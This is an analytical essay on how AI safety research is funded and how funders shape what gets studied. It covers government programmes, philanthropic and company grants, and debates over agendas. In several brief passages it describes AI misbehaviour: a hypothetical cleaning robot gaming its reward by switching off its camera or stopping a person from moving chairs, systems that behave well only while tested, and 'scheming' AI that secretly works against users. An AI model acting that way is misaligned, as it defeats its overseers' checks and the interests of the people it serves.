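NSF announced the first awards, which totalled $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most concerned machines that move or control equipment, such as self-driving cars, home robots and power grids. Only two were mainly about AI that generates text or other content. One, at Harvard, aimed to give mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended.

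Open Philanthropy made its grant because of potential risks from advanced AI, and probably would not have chosen so many projects on vehicles and robots itself. But the rules favoured those projects, because an engineer can list the road conditions in which a car has to be safe, while nobody can yet write such a list for a machine more capable than its designers.

NSF's call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* covered only fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so the programme could end without anyone cancelling it. NSF's page for the programme now lists it as archived.

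In June 2026 the NSF and DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, announced AI Forge, a programme that NSF says is meant to achieve breakthroughs in AI for national security. University teams will work on interpretability (finding out why a system behaves as it does) and control (keeping a system within limits even if its goals can't be trusted). They will also study how to protect systems from attackers, which the earlier programme had excluded.

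AI Forge projects can receive $750,000 to $3 million and last up to a year, according to DARPA (2026). GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so there are no results yet.

### Two British programmes

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to back risky research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want an AI system to propose an action, such as a plan for balancing an electricity grid, together with a mathematical proof that the action stays within limits people have set. A simpler program would check the proof and block the action if the proof failed. The proof would apply to a mathematical description of the grid, so an error in the description could still cause a blackout.

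Programme directors at ARIA design their programmes and largely decide what to fund. One expert's enthusiasm can therefore be enough to secure funding, as when Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, chose projects more as a research council would. In July 2025 it started the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million (UK AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. The Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total rose to £27 million.

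The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first competition. More than 800 proposals arrived from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. At most 7.5% of all proposals succeeded, less than half the rate at America's main medical research funder, though 59% of the shortlisted projects were funded.

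The winners work on a much wider range of subjects than the NSF's. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should be made to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new way to train AI. Many settings of a network's connections can fit the same data, and existing training methods give engineers little idea which one they will get. With the new method, engineers know the probabilities in advance, so they might be able to steer training away from dangerous results.

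### C$300 million for LawZero

On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio had started the year before. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that Canada is to pay C$150 million and Germany €100 million (just over C$160 million). The C$300 million is about US$216 million, at an assumed 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that donors had given LawZero just over US$35 million by August 2025.

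LawZero is developing a system it calls Scientist AI. AI companies mostly build agents, systems that act on their own to achieve a goal. Bengio wants a system that estimates what is true and has no goals, which would leave it no reason to deceive anyone. One part proposes explanations, another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Scientist AI could supervise another company's agent and stop actions that seem dangerous.

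Nobody has shown that a system can stay free of goals as it becomes very capable. Even if it can, a good predictor would also be useful inside an agent, so safety would depend partly on who used it.

Ministers' reasons for the funding had as much to do with national independence as with safety. In the announcement by LawZero (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says the money will help build AI "responsibly, and on Canadian terms". His German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, mentions technological sovereignty. The two men had agreed in December 2025 to cooperate on AI and digital sovereignty, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its computers in Canada with two Canadian companies.

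The announcement mentions no competition open to other groups. The first 60 Alignment Project grants averaged at most £450,000, and at that size the two governments could have funded about 360 projects with the same money. But none of those teams would have had enough computing power to train a large system, and LawZero's idea needs a test at that scale. Few other groups could have offered ministers a founder as well known as Bengio.

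### Gifts from AI companies

OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project on 19 February 2026, Business Today reported. The grant makes up about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* sensibly argues for supporting outside researchers because, if companies' methods fail on more capable systems, the field will need people who have been working on other approaches.

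Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, pledged on 15 October 2026 to give $50 million of computing time a year for five years to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. The recipients include Imperial College London and a laboratory it founded with Oxford and University College London, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), a report for Imperial's student newspaper. At the time of the report, Imperial had not said which of its projects would benefit.

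The amount of computing such a gift provides depends on the price per hour. If an hour on one advanced chip costs $3, $50 million pays for about 1,900 chips running continuously for a year. At $2 an hour, it pays for about 2,850. Either amount would be very useful to a university, but an institute cannot pay researchers with computing time. It records the time as a restricted gift, and a group without money for staff may be unable to use it.

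Nvidia also donated computing to LawZero (2026). According to Observer, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori has bought $108.3 million of computing from the cloud company CoreWeave for universities and non-profit institutes. The gift is for science and AI research in general, so it doesn't count as AI safety funding. CoreWeave runs on Nvidia's technology, so gifts like this support demand for Nvidia's chips.

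Companies can also give researchers access to their models, which can be worth more to a safety researcher than a grant. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but outsiders need the developer's permission to examine a secret model's internal workings or test it before release.

### One private grant for comparison

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution pays for alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads the group. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder so far.

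The base alone would pay for 72 of the NSF's largest awards. The table converts pounds to dollars at about $1.34 per pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's grant.

| Programme | Sum | In US dollars | Who chooses | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | $20 million planned | $20 million | NSF staff, advised by outside reviewers | American universities and non-profits |
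| Safeguarded AI (2024) | £59 million | $79 million | ARIA's programme director | Teams working on mathematical guarantees |
| Alignment Project (2025) | £27 million | $36 million | UK AI Security Institute, with outside reviewers | Researchers in any country |
| LawZero (2026) | Up to C$300 million | $216 million | The Canadian and German governments | LawZero |
| Nvidia's British pledge (2026) | $250 million of computing | $250 million | Nvidia | Laboratories in Britain |
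| Resolution (2026) | Up to $160 million | $160 million | Coefficient's staff | Resolution |

The four government programmes add up to about $350 million over several years, including contributions from donors and companies. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. The government total excludes what governments spend on their own researchers, but public money has clearly not replaced the field's largest donor.

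### Which subjects have gained

AI companies do a lot of safety research, so public funders and donors can achieve more by paying for what the companies neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The last column of the table below adds large funding from outside those companies' research budgets.

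| Subject | Share of the companies' papers | Outside funding |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% | No large programme of its own |
| Interpretability | 24% | AI Forge |
| Robustness, or good behaviour in unusual situations | 13% | The NSF's 2023 programme and AI Forge |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3% | Safeguarded AI and LawZero |
| Small demonstrations of deception and other bad behaviour | 1% | Redwood Research |
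| Control of systems that can't be trusted | 0% | AI Forge and Redwood Research |

Human feedback came first because it also made chatbots more helpful, and so easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to study systems that are safe by design, and governments have since paid for this work. Their prediction about demonstrations of bad behaviour was less accurate. They did not expect companies to become much more interested in these, but Anthropic has since published several. The count misses work that companies keep secret, so companies may have been working on a subject even if its share is 0%.

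The independent groups that have most clearly benefited do technical work. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to deceive people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, another research group, received commitments of over $30 million from several funders in 2025.

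These figures suggest that technical work on present AI systems is now well funded while broad studies of threats to civilisation are not. Resolution's first grant is up to eight times what Open Philanthropy had given FHI, one of the older institutes, by July 2022.

The large technical grants go largely to work on AI systems that don't exist yet, including work by LawZero, Resolution and many of the Alignment Project's researchers. The NSF's funding for self-driving cars deals much more with present systems, but the NSF spent far less. Calling this work "well funded" also needs qualifying, because more than nine-tenths of applicants to the Alignment Project got nothing.

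Coefficient Giving's funding for protection against engineered diseases and other biological threats has also grown quickly, from $30 million in 2024 to over $150 million in the first part of 2026. This is a fivefold increase, compared with an expected sixfold increase for its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work. Coefficient Giving also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI and is starting to study its economic effects.

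The amount spent on broad studies, such as comparisons of extinction risks or research on how civilisations recover from disasters, is unknown, and Coefficient's published totals do not list it separately. As a field's funding grows, a subject within it can receive more money but a smaller share of the total. Suppose a funder spends $168 million on technical work and $10 million on broad studies in one year, then $1,000 million and $20 million two years later. Spending on broad studies has doubled, but its share has fallen from 5.6% to 2%.

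FHI closed with money it couldn't spend, so low spending on similar institutes could reflect a shortage of places to send money as much as a lack of donor interest. Technical work also costs more because it needs computing as well as people, while a philosopher may need only a salary.

Technical AI research has gained far more money than broad studies appear to have, but nobody has shown that broad studies receive less than they used to. To find out, someone would have to sort every grant from the main funders over several years by subject. Rejected applications would be just as useful, since they would show whether institutes are asking for money and failing to get it.

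### Elections, security and salaries

Government funding is unstable too. The NSF's first programme lasted two budget years. AI Forge follows the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and its organisers will revise the list of research challenges every six months. A doctorate usually takes four years or more, so a professor who hires a doctoral student on a one-year AI Forge project has to find another grant almost at once. LawZero depends on two governments, either of which could lose an election before paying its full share.

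LawZero's announcement says "up to" C$300 million, so the full amount is not guaranteed. If LawZero signs leases and hires staff on the assumption that all of it will arrive, it takes on some of the risk that hurt the recipients of FTX's grants, though a government is much less likely than a cryptocurrency exchange to collapse suddenly.

National security has become a more common reason for funding this research. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and AI Forge accepts only American universities. Security officials can defend a budget that politicians might mock if its stated purpose were preventing extinction, as Congress once mocked the search for extraterrestrials. The research can be much the same under either justification. AI Forge's plans include work on keeping human control over future, more capable systems, which was MIRI's concern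 20 years earlier.

The disadvantage is that security agencies also want AI to be useful to them, and AI Forge's organisers hope the research will help agencies adopt it faster. A researcher who found that a system should not be used would disappoint the client, even though the finding would be good safety research. Countries that treat AI as a source of national power may also share less of their work, although every country would benefit from a method for keeping AI under control.

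Relying on AI companies creates a different problem, since their own systems are under study. According to DARPA, eight leading AI companies attended the workshop that defined AI Forge's challenges. Leaving them out would have been foolish, because they know more than anyone about how their systems fail. But a company has reason to favour research that will improve its product over research that might delay its release.

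The companies also compete with the institutes for researchers. An NSF award of $1.5 million over four years is $375,000 a year, which has to cover a team and its overhead. Resolution says it pays well above university and non-profit norms but can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to raise salaries, and looks for company employees who might start their own groups. These efforts could bring good people back to independent research, but they will make hiring harder for institutes like CSER, which can't set their own salaries.

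### Which safeguards outsiders can check

OpenAI says its money does not influence how the Alignment Project chooses research. This is believable for the first round, because the fund had opened seven months before OpenAI announced its grant, and experts had already reviewed many proposals by then. OpenAI says the money allowed the institute to support more of the projects that had passed review. At a generous average of £450,000 each, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects.

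The institute has published the winners' names, so anyone can look for projects that seem chosen to suit OpenAI. A stronger test would compare the reviewers' scores for the winners with those for the 41 shortlisted proposals that failed. If the institute published the scores without names, readers could check whether the highest-scoring proposals had won. Without the scores, readers largely have to trust the institute and OpenAI about how the winners were selected.

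The second round will be harder to judge, because the institute will know from the start that OpenAI is a backer and might give again. The institute also wants OpenAI's cooperation because, Carrillo reports, it will test new models from OpenAI and other developers before their release. There is no evidence that it has favoured OpenAI in choosing grants or testing models, but a promise about grant selection does not cover the tests.

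The Alignment Project also has a more ordinary conflict of interest. According to The Alignment Project, Bengio is one of the advisers who guide its research priorities, and his organisation, LawZero, won one of its grants. He may have had no part in that decision, and LawZero would be a strong candidate in any such competition. But the institute's account of the selection mentions no rule for advisers whose organisations apply. FLI's 2015 competition had the same gap.

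The NSF's rules were better. They named the donors, described what the donors could see and barred the donors' staff from proposals. Applicants received the reviews of their own work, so each could check at least one decision. The awards are some evidence that the rules worked, because a donor worried about superintelligence had helped pay for a lot of research on cars and robots. However, Open Philanthropy helped set the programme's goals, and no rule about reviewers could remove that influence.

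ARIA is harder to examine because Parliament exempted it from Britain's freedom of information law when it created the agency. A citizen therefore cannot use that law to demand the reasons for a grant. Supporters of the exemption argued that it would spare a small staff a lot of paperwork.

BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Its independent board and its advisory council together include two former prime ministers, neither from a country that is funding it. These people could resist a minister who wanted a particular result. But two governments have now promised LawZero several times what its donors had given by August 2025, and the announcement includes neither a payment schedule nor the conditions for receiving the full amount. If the governments published the agreement, outsiders could see whether a minister can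 stop the money when the research becomes inconvenient.

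## How the need for money and approval shapes what is studied

Funders can also influence research without cutting off anyone's money. They can pick researchers who already agree with them. Researchers can change their subject, or the words they use for it, to please a funder or a reviewer, and they can leave an unwelcome result unpublished.

A reader who sees only the published papers can't tell whether the donor chose researchers who were already worried, researchers wrote alarmed papers to win grants, or reassuring results went unpublished. Suppose 30 of 100 AI researchers think advanced AI is very dangerous, and a donor pays 20 of the 100 to write a paper each. If the donor picks only from the 30, every paper will warn of danger, although every author is sincere and nobody has changed her mind. If the donor picks at random, about 14 of the 20 will be unworried. Those 14 might still warn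 of danger in the hope of another grant, or they might find little danger and publish nothing. Either way, the published papers would all warn of danger.

| Form of influence | Evidence that would reveal it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Rejected and accepted applications, with the views each applicant had stated beforehand | Sceptics who never applied |
| Adaptation | The same researcher's proposals and drafts from before and after a grant | New evidence that changed her mind |
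| Silence | A public list of planned studies, to compare with the published ones | Studies that failed or that nobody had time to finish |

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is honest. If 50 of 100 studies find danger, and researchers publish all of those but only 20 of the 50 reassuring ones, 71% of the published studies will find danger.

Evidence about existential-risk research is rarely this good. It consists mostly of testimony, published research agendas and a few studies of the literature.

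### From ideal reasoners to a cleaning robot

Adaptation is easiest to see when speakers change their words to suit their audience. In 2015, just after publishing a best-seller about the dangers of superintelligence, Bostrom avoided the subject of existential risk at the Royal Society. FLI kept the word "extinction" out of its open letter that year. Research agendas, in which scientists tell each other what to work on, changed in a similar way.

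*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, consisted largely of mathematical questions about ideal reasoners. Two years later, this kind of work left Open Philanthropy's reviewers unimpressed. MIRI relied on donors who already took superintelligence seriously, so it had little need to write for people who did not.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) addressed machine-learning researchers. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. Its owners can't check every object it throws away. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting,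 and habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could test ideas about these problems on existing systems. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for the time a detour takes. It will go straight through the vase, because 10 is more than 9. The designer could subtract a penalty for changing the room:

score = task reward − λ × *d*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>0</sub>).

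Here *d* is the distance between the room's present state, *s<sub>t</sub>*, and its starting state, *s*<sub>0</sub>, and λ is the weight the designer gives to leaving things alone. This example ignores the change from moving the box itself. If a broken vase adds 1 to the distance and λ is 3, the direct route scores 7, so the robot takes the detour. But if someone then rearranges five chairs and adds 5 to the distance, the robot loses 15 points, which gives it a reason to stop her.

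Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The chairs no longer matter, since the person would have moved them anyway. This doesn't always work either, because a robot already carrying something heavy can do damage by suddenly stopping.

A machine that obstructs people because its goal omits something they want is a small version of what Bostrom and MIRI feared. Amodei and colleagues knew of the connection and cited earlier work on "low impact" machines and on machines that resist shutdown. But they thought that discussing extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could make the conversation speculative and imprecise. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

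The authors may have meant what they wrote, although this looks like adaptation. Someone can fear superintelligence and still think that experiments on present systems are the quickest way to learn about it. By the time Amodei signed the statement on extinction in 2023, he was head of Anthropic and hundreds of scientists were willing to sign too. He could have held that view all along or become more worried in the meantime. The published paper isn't enough to tell which.

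The change of language brought the subject a much larger audience. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda that led to later work on alignment, control and interpretability. MIRI's agenda had no comparable effect on mainstream machine learning.

The focus on problems that could be studied at small scale made it easy to leave out others. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists five problems, none of which concerns a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. Nobody had such a system to experiment on at the time, but researchers now treat this behavior as one of the main obstacles to trusting safety tests. Describing safety as a set of practical machine-learning problems also let people do safety research without caring about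 its original purpose.

Four years later Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, remarked that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They offered four reasons:

- Human survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for a single researcher.
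- Computer scientists did not have a habit of writing about the possible harm from their inventions.
- Most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems, and researchers found it easier to explain with those.
- The idea had reached the public through science fiction, which put some academics off.

Only the last is clearly about approval, though a wish for approval may have strengthened the habit of explaining the work through smaller problems. The agendas they knew included MIRI's, so even MIRI, which depended on people who already believed in the risk, had not written about extinction at length in a technical document. Pressure from sceptical scientists therefore can't be the whole explanation.

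Critch and Krueger put extinction back in the title, but they were careful not to claim that it was likely. They chose it over other catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They also avoided relying on superintelligence, which many AI scientists ridiculed. Instead they used the term "prepotent" for an AI system that would change the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. A system might be prepotent without being as intelligent as a person.

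They then examined 29 research directions and discussed the possible harmful side effects of each. Readers could again see how each technical problem might affect human survival, which the 2016 paper no longer showed, but sceptical reviewers also had more speculation to object to.

### How broad the field should be

In 2015 Bostrom feared that adaptation would let near-term problems "swallow up" the longer term. In the same conversation he also told Khatchadourian that links with other researchers could make his subject "part of a larger continuum of things to work on".

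In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) want researchers to embrace that continuum. They think associating AI safety closely with existential risk may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, lead the public to think the whole field is about extinction, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. They compare AI safety with the safety of aircraft and medicines, which engineers improved without first agreeing on the worst thing that could happen.

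They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed references from 11 influential papers, and chose 383 of 2,783 papers. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual cases in the data, such as a photograph with the wrong label. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes systems that resist correction or change their own code.

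The type of risk closest to Bostrom's concerns came last in their figures, which could be read as support for him, but the search affected the ranking. Papers from the databases had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians call a method "robust" if it copes well with noise. The search also excluded most preprints, as well as forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about superintelligence often publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. The review is good evidence that AI safety has a large peer-reviewed literature about ordinary failures, but it doesn't reliably measure how much work of each kind exists.

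In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favour an even simpler definition, under which AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An algorithm that unfairly rejects job applicants would then be as much a safety problem as one that escapes human control.

Broad definitions of the field make it easier to get money from science funders, who can support it without taking a position on extinction. They are riskier for a researcher who studies only extinction, because she benefits only if the total budget grows faster than her subject's share of it shrinks. If a £3 million fund for her subject becomes a £40 million fund for AI safety in general, and 5% goes to her subject, it will receive £2 million instead of £3 million. If the general fund is £80 million, the same share will be £4 million.

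Some researchers worried about extinction have stopped trying to please other scientists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that trains its own recruits, finds its own donors and publishes on its own forums. Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, had asked researchers outside universities why they did not submit work to machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers and were too busy.

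AI safety researchers have a reason to hurry. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. But outside reviewers catch mistakes that researchers share with their friends. One group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its users, with the work of researchers in the 1970s who claimed apes had learned language. Those researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. The critics accept that scheming is a serious risk, and think this makes careful evidence more important.

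People inside the field have made similar complaints. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), held between March 2023 and February 2024, included a question about the field's mistakes. Common answers were that it had relied too much on theory and had been too insular. When donors' money means researchers don't need scientists' approval, the researchers can also miss criticism they need.

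### Whom the donors choose

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out in detail how a network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for it is "misguided", and he blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and of the grantmakers associated with them.

A donor's preference can influence research well beyond the donor's own grants. According to Transformer, some university researchers took up interpretability because so many students wanted supervisors for it. Others complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering methods that language researchers already knew. But the field's popularity doesn't prove that the money came first. Interpretability also attracts researchers because it offers many small problems and because a reliable way to read a network's workings would be extremely useful.

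The Center for AI Safety has received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, yet its leader, Hendrycks, has publicly attacked a subject that grantmakers like. This is some evidence that the funder cannot keep its grantees quiet. But a student looking for a first grant may feel less free to speak than the leader of a well-known organisation.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a community sustains itself. It starts with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and eventually takes a job building language models. Much of the selection happens through years of reading and friendship, before she applies for a grant.

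In a qualitative study, they analysed four places where the community forms its beliefs: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. They wanted to know how members' social, intellectual and organisational habits keep the community going. They conclude that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that outsiders should understand this before judging the results. CITP, Princeton's technology policy research centre, hosted a talk on the work in progress and on a companion project about the working habits of alignment researchers.

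This approach is good at showing how funding and belief reinforce each other. A donor persuaded by a forecast pays for a prize, which attracts people who make more forecasts. The approach is less good at showing whether the beliefs are wrong. Physicists also have student clubs, preferred reading and prizes, and Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth without comparing it with another. A similar study of AI ethics researchers might well find similar habits but different donors.

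### A warning about money

Cremer, who had worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who was at CSER, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They thought studying global catastrophes was vital, but argued that the existing methods were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger.

Cremer and Kemp's main target was what they called the techno-utopian approach. It defines an existential risk by the loss of enormous future value, and so includes a future in which humanity survives but never develops the technology to spread through space. In the 2024 version they argue that most people don't share the utilitarian and longtermist values behind this definition. They also think it suits the interests of elites who are adding to the danger. If they are right, donors from the technology industry have a motive to select researchers who use it.

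Defenders of the field can reply that extinction is bad on almost any view of ethics. Work on engineered pandemics or AI control would still be worthwhile without this definition, though the longtermist reason for prioritizing it would no longer apply.

Cremer and Kemp also wrote on the EA Forum that, before they published, senior scholars had told them privately that criticism of central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, and they said many people in the movement had read the draft fairly and disagreed politely. In a later Vox article, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) described a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

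This is evidence that people were afraid, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy punished anyone. Fear can be enough to silence people even if the funder would have done nothing. Defenders of effective altruism point out that its members often publish criticism and rarely seem to suffer for it. In a forum discussion started by Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, one reader found some of Cremer's concerns "very legitimate", objected to a few of her remarks and hoped she would keep talking to the community. Friendly replies like this are reassuring, but only critics who have already spoken can receive them.

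Direct evidence of silence is stronger for AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff reviewed papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that the reviews influenced which projects people would start, since nobody wants to spend months on something the company won't release. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its harms.

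These accounts are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances, but an earlier case is public. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its research on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove its employees' names. She says Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out in 2021 and became famous, but colleagues with less standing may have become more reluctant to publish similar criticism.

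Donors and companies also want opposite results. A study that finds little danger might disappoint a donor worried about extinction, but it would please a company. Researchers who depend on both could face pressure in both directions, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

### Eugenics and paid alarm

Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and joined Torres in a much more hostile criticism of the field. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the site. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

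Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that these movements form a bundle rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the bundle motivates much of the race to build machines with general intelligence. They think old attitudes such as racism and ableism persist in the bundle. They also think AI companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for systems that already harm marginalised people. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper, also mocks the vast sums that companies say they need to reach utopia.

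They are right that many of these people have a shared history. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom joined the extropians' discussion group in 1996 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later. Sandberg had belonged to the same group. Tallinn has backed both AI companies and the institutes. Some of this probably influenced whom the institutes hired or what they found interesting.

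A shared history does not show that the members of these movements now want the same thing. MIRI, which came out of these circles, campaigns to stop the race that Gebru and Torres say the bundle drives. The origin of an argument also does not settle whether it is true. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after watching their own technology improve, and someone who has never heard of transhumanism can follow their reasoning.

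The two sides agree more on policy than their language suggests. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures for each, and no longer trying to build machines that can do everything. Many people who fear superintelligence would welcome it if companies followed this advice. The NSF's programme on safe systems, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, took much the same approach.

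Critics on the American right make nearly the opposite complaint, that the field obstructs technology. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would damage start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a Californian safety law that exempted businesses with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Weiss-Blatt and The Stanford Review had earlier criticised donors more directly, arguing that they pay for organisations, articles and campaigns that make alarm look widespread.

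Donors pay for those things, but the prominent AI scientists who warned about extinction did not need donors' money. The charge of financial influence is more plausible for a young advocacy group with a single large donor. Such a group may believe everything it publishes and still exist because the donor chose to fund those views.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for essays that contradicted its own view of AI, and in 2025 it launched a $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. This spending doesn't fit the idea that it wants to frighten people away from technology. The charge that it funds only alarming research is false, though it could still be giving too much to such research.

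### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of existential-risk research often say that it takes money and attention away from people AI already harms, for example through biased decisions about jobs or policing. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They also describe a complaint from the other side, that calls for justice or inclusion are hard for engineers to turn into changes to a system.

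To measure how far apart the two groups are, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that did not belong, which left 6,442. Similar numbers matched only safety keywords (2,874) and only ethics keywords (2,959), while 609 matched both.

They then looked at who wrote papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. For safety researchers the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but a collaboration between the two groups counts against each of them. The percentages fit together if 1,000 collaborations divide like this:

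| Collaboration | Number |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 469 |
| Two ethics researchers | 362 |
| One of each | 169 |

If the same people had paired up at random, about 506 of the 1,000 pairs, or 51%, would still have joined two members of the same community. The actual share was 83%, so the separation is real, but smaller than that figure alone suggests. Much of the collaboration between communities also depends on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share that stayed within one community rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

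Individual authors are less divided than their collaborations. Of the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers, just over half (2,328) had used words from both lists. A single keyword from the second list was enough to put an author in this group, so it probably includes many people with only a slight interest in the other subject.

None of this shows that either group takes anything from the other. Researchers who trained in different departments would write separately even if both groups had unlimited money.

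Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument more directly in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and published their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and said how worried they were. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People in all groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

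This is good evidence that the public can hold more than one worry about AI at once. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because a funder can't spend the same money twice. It also provides little evidence about politicians, who have time for only a few laws each year, or about the effect of years of news coverage rather than a handful of headlines.

Whether money for one subject comes at another's expense depends on the funder. Suppose a research council has £20 million for AI and gives £5 million more of it to research on loss of control. The other AI subjects then have £5 million less between them. Coefficient Giving chooses among a wider range of causes, including global health and pandemics, so if it gave less to AI safety, the money might go to malaria nets rather than to research on biased algorithms. Measuring distraction properly would require finding out what each funder would otherwise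 have paid for.

### Disclosure, opponents and rules

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and some writers already practise it. Transformer told readers in the middle of its article on insularity that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which lets them allow for possible bias. The article is also an example of a grantee criticising its donor's field. But one funder supplies so much of the field's money that many disclosures are nearly identical, so they don't help readers decide whom to believe, and they can't show which papers were never written.

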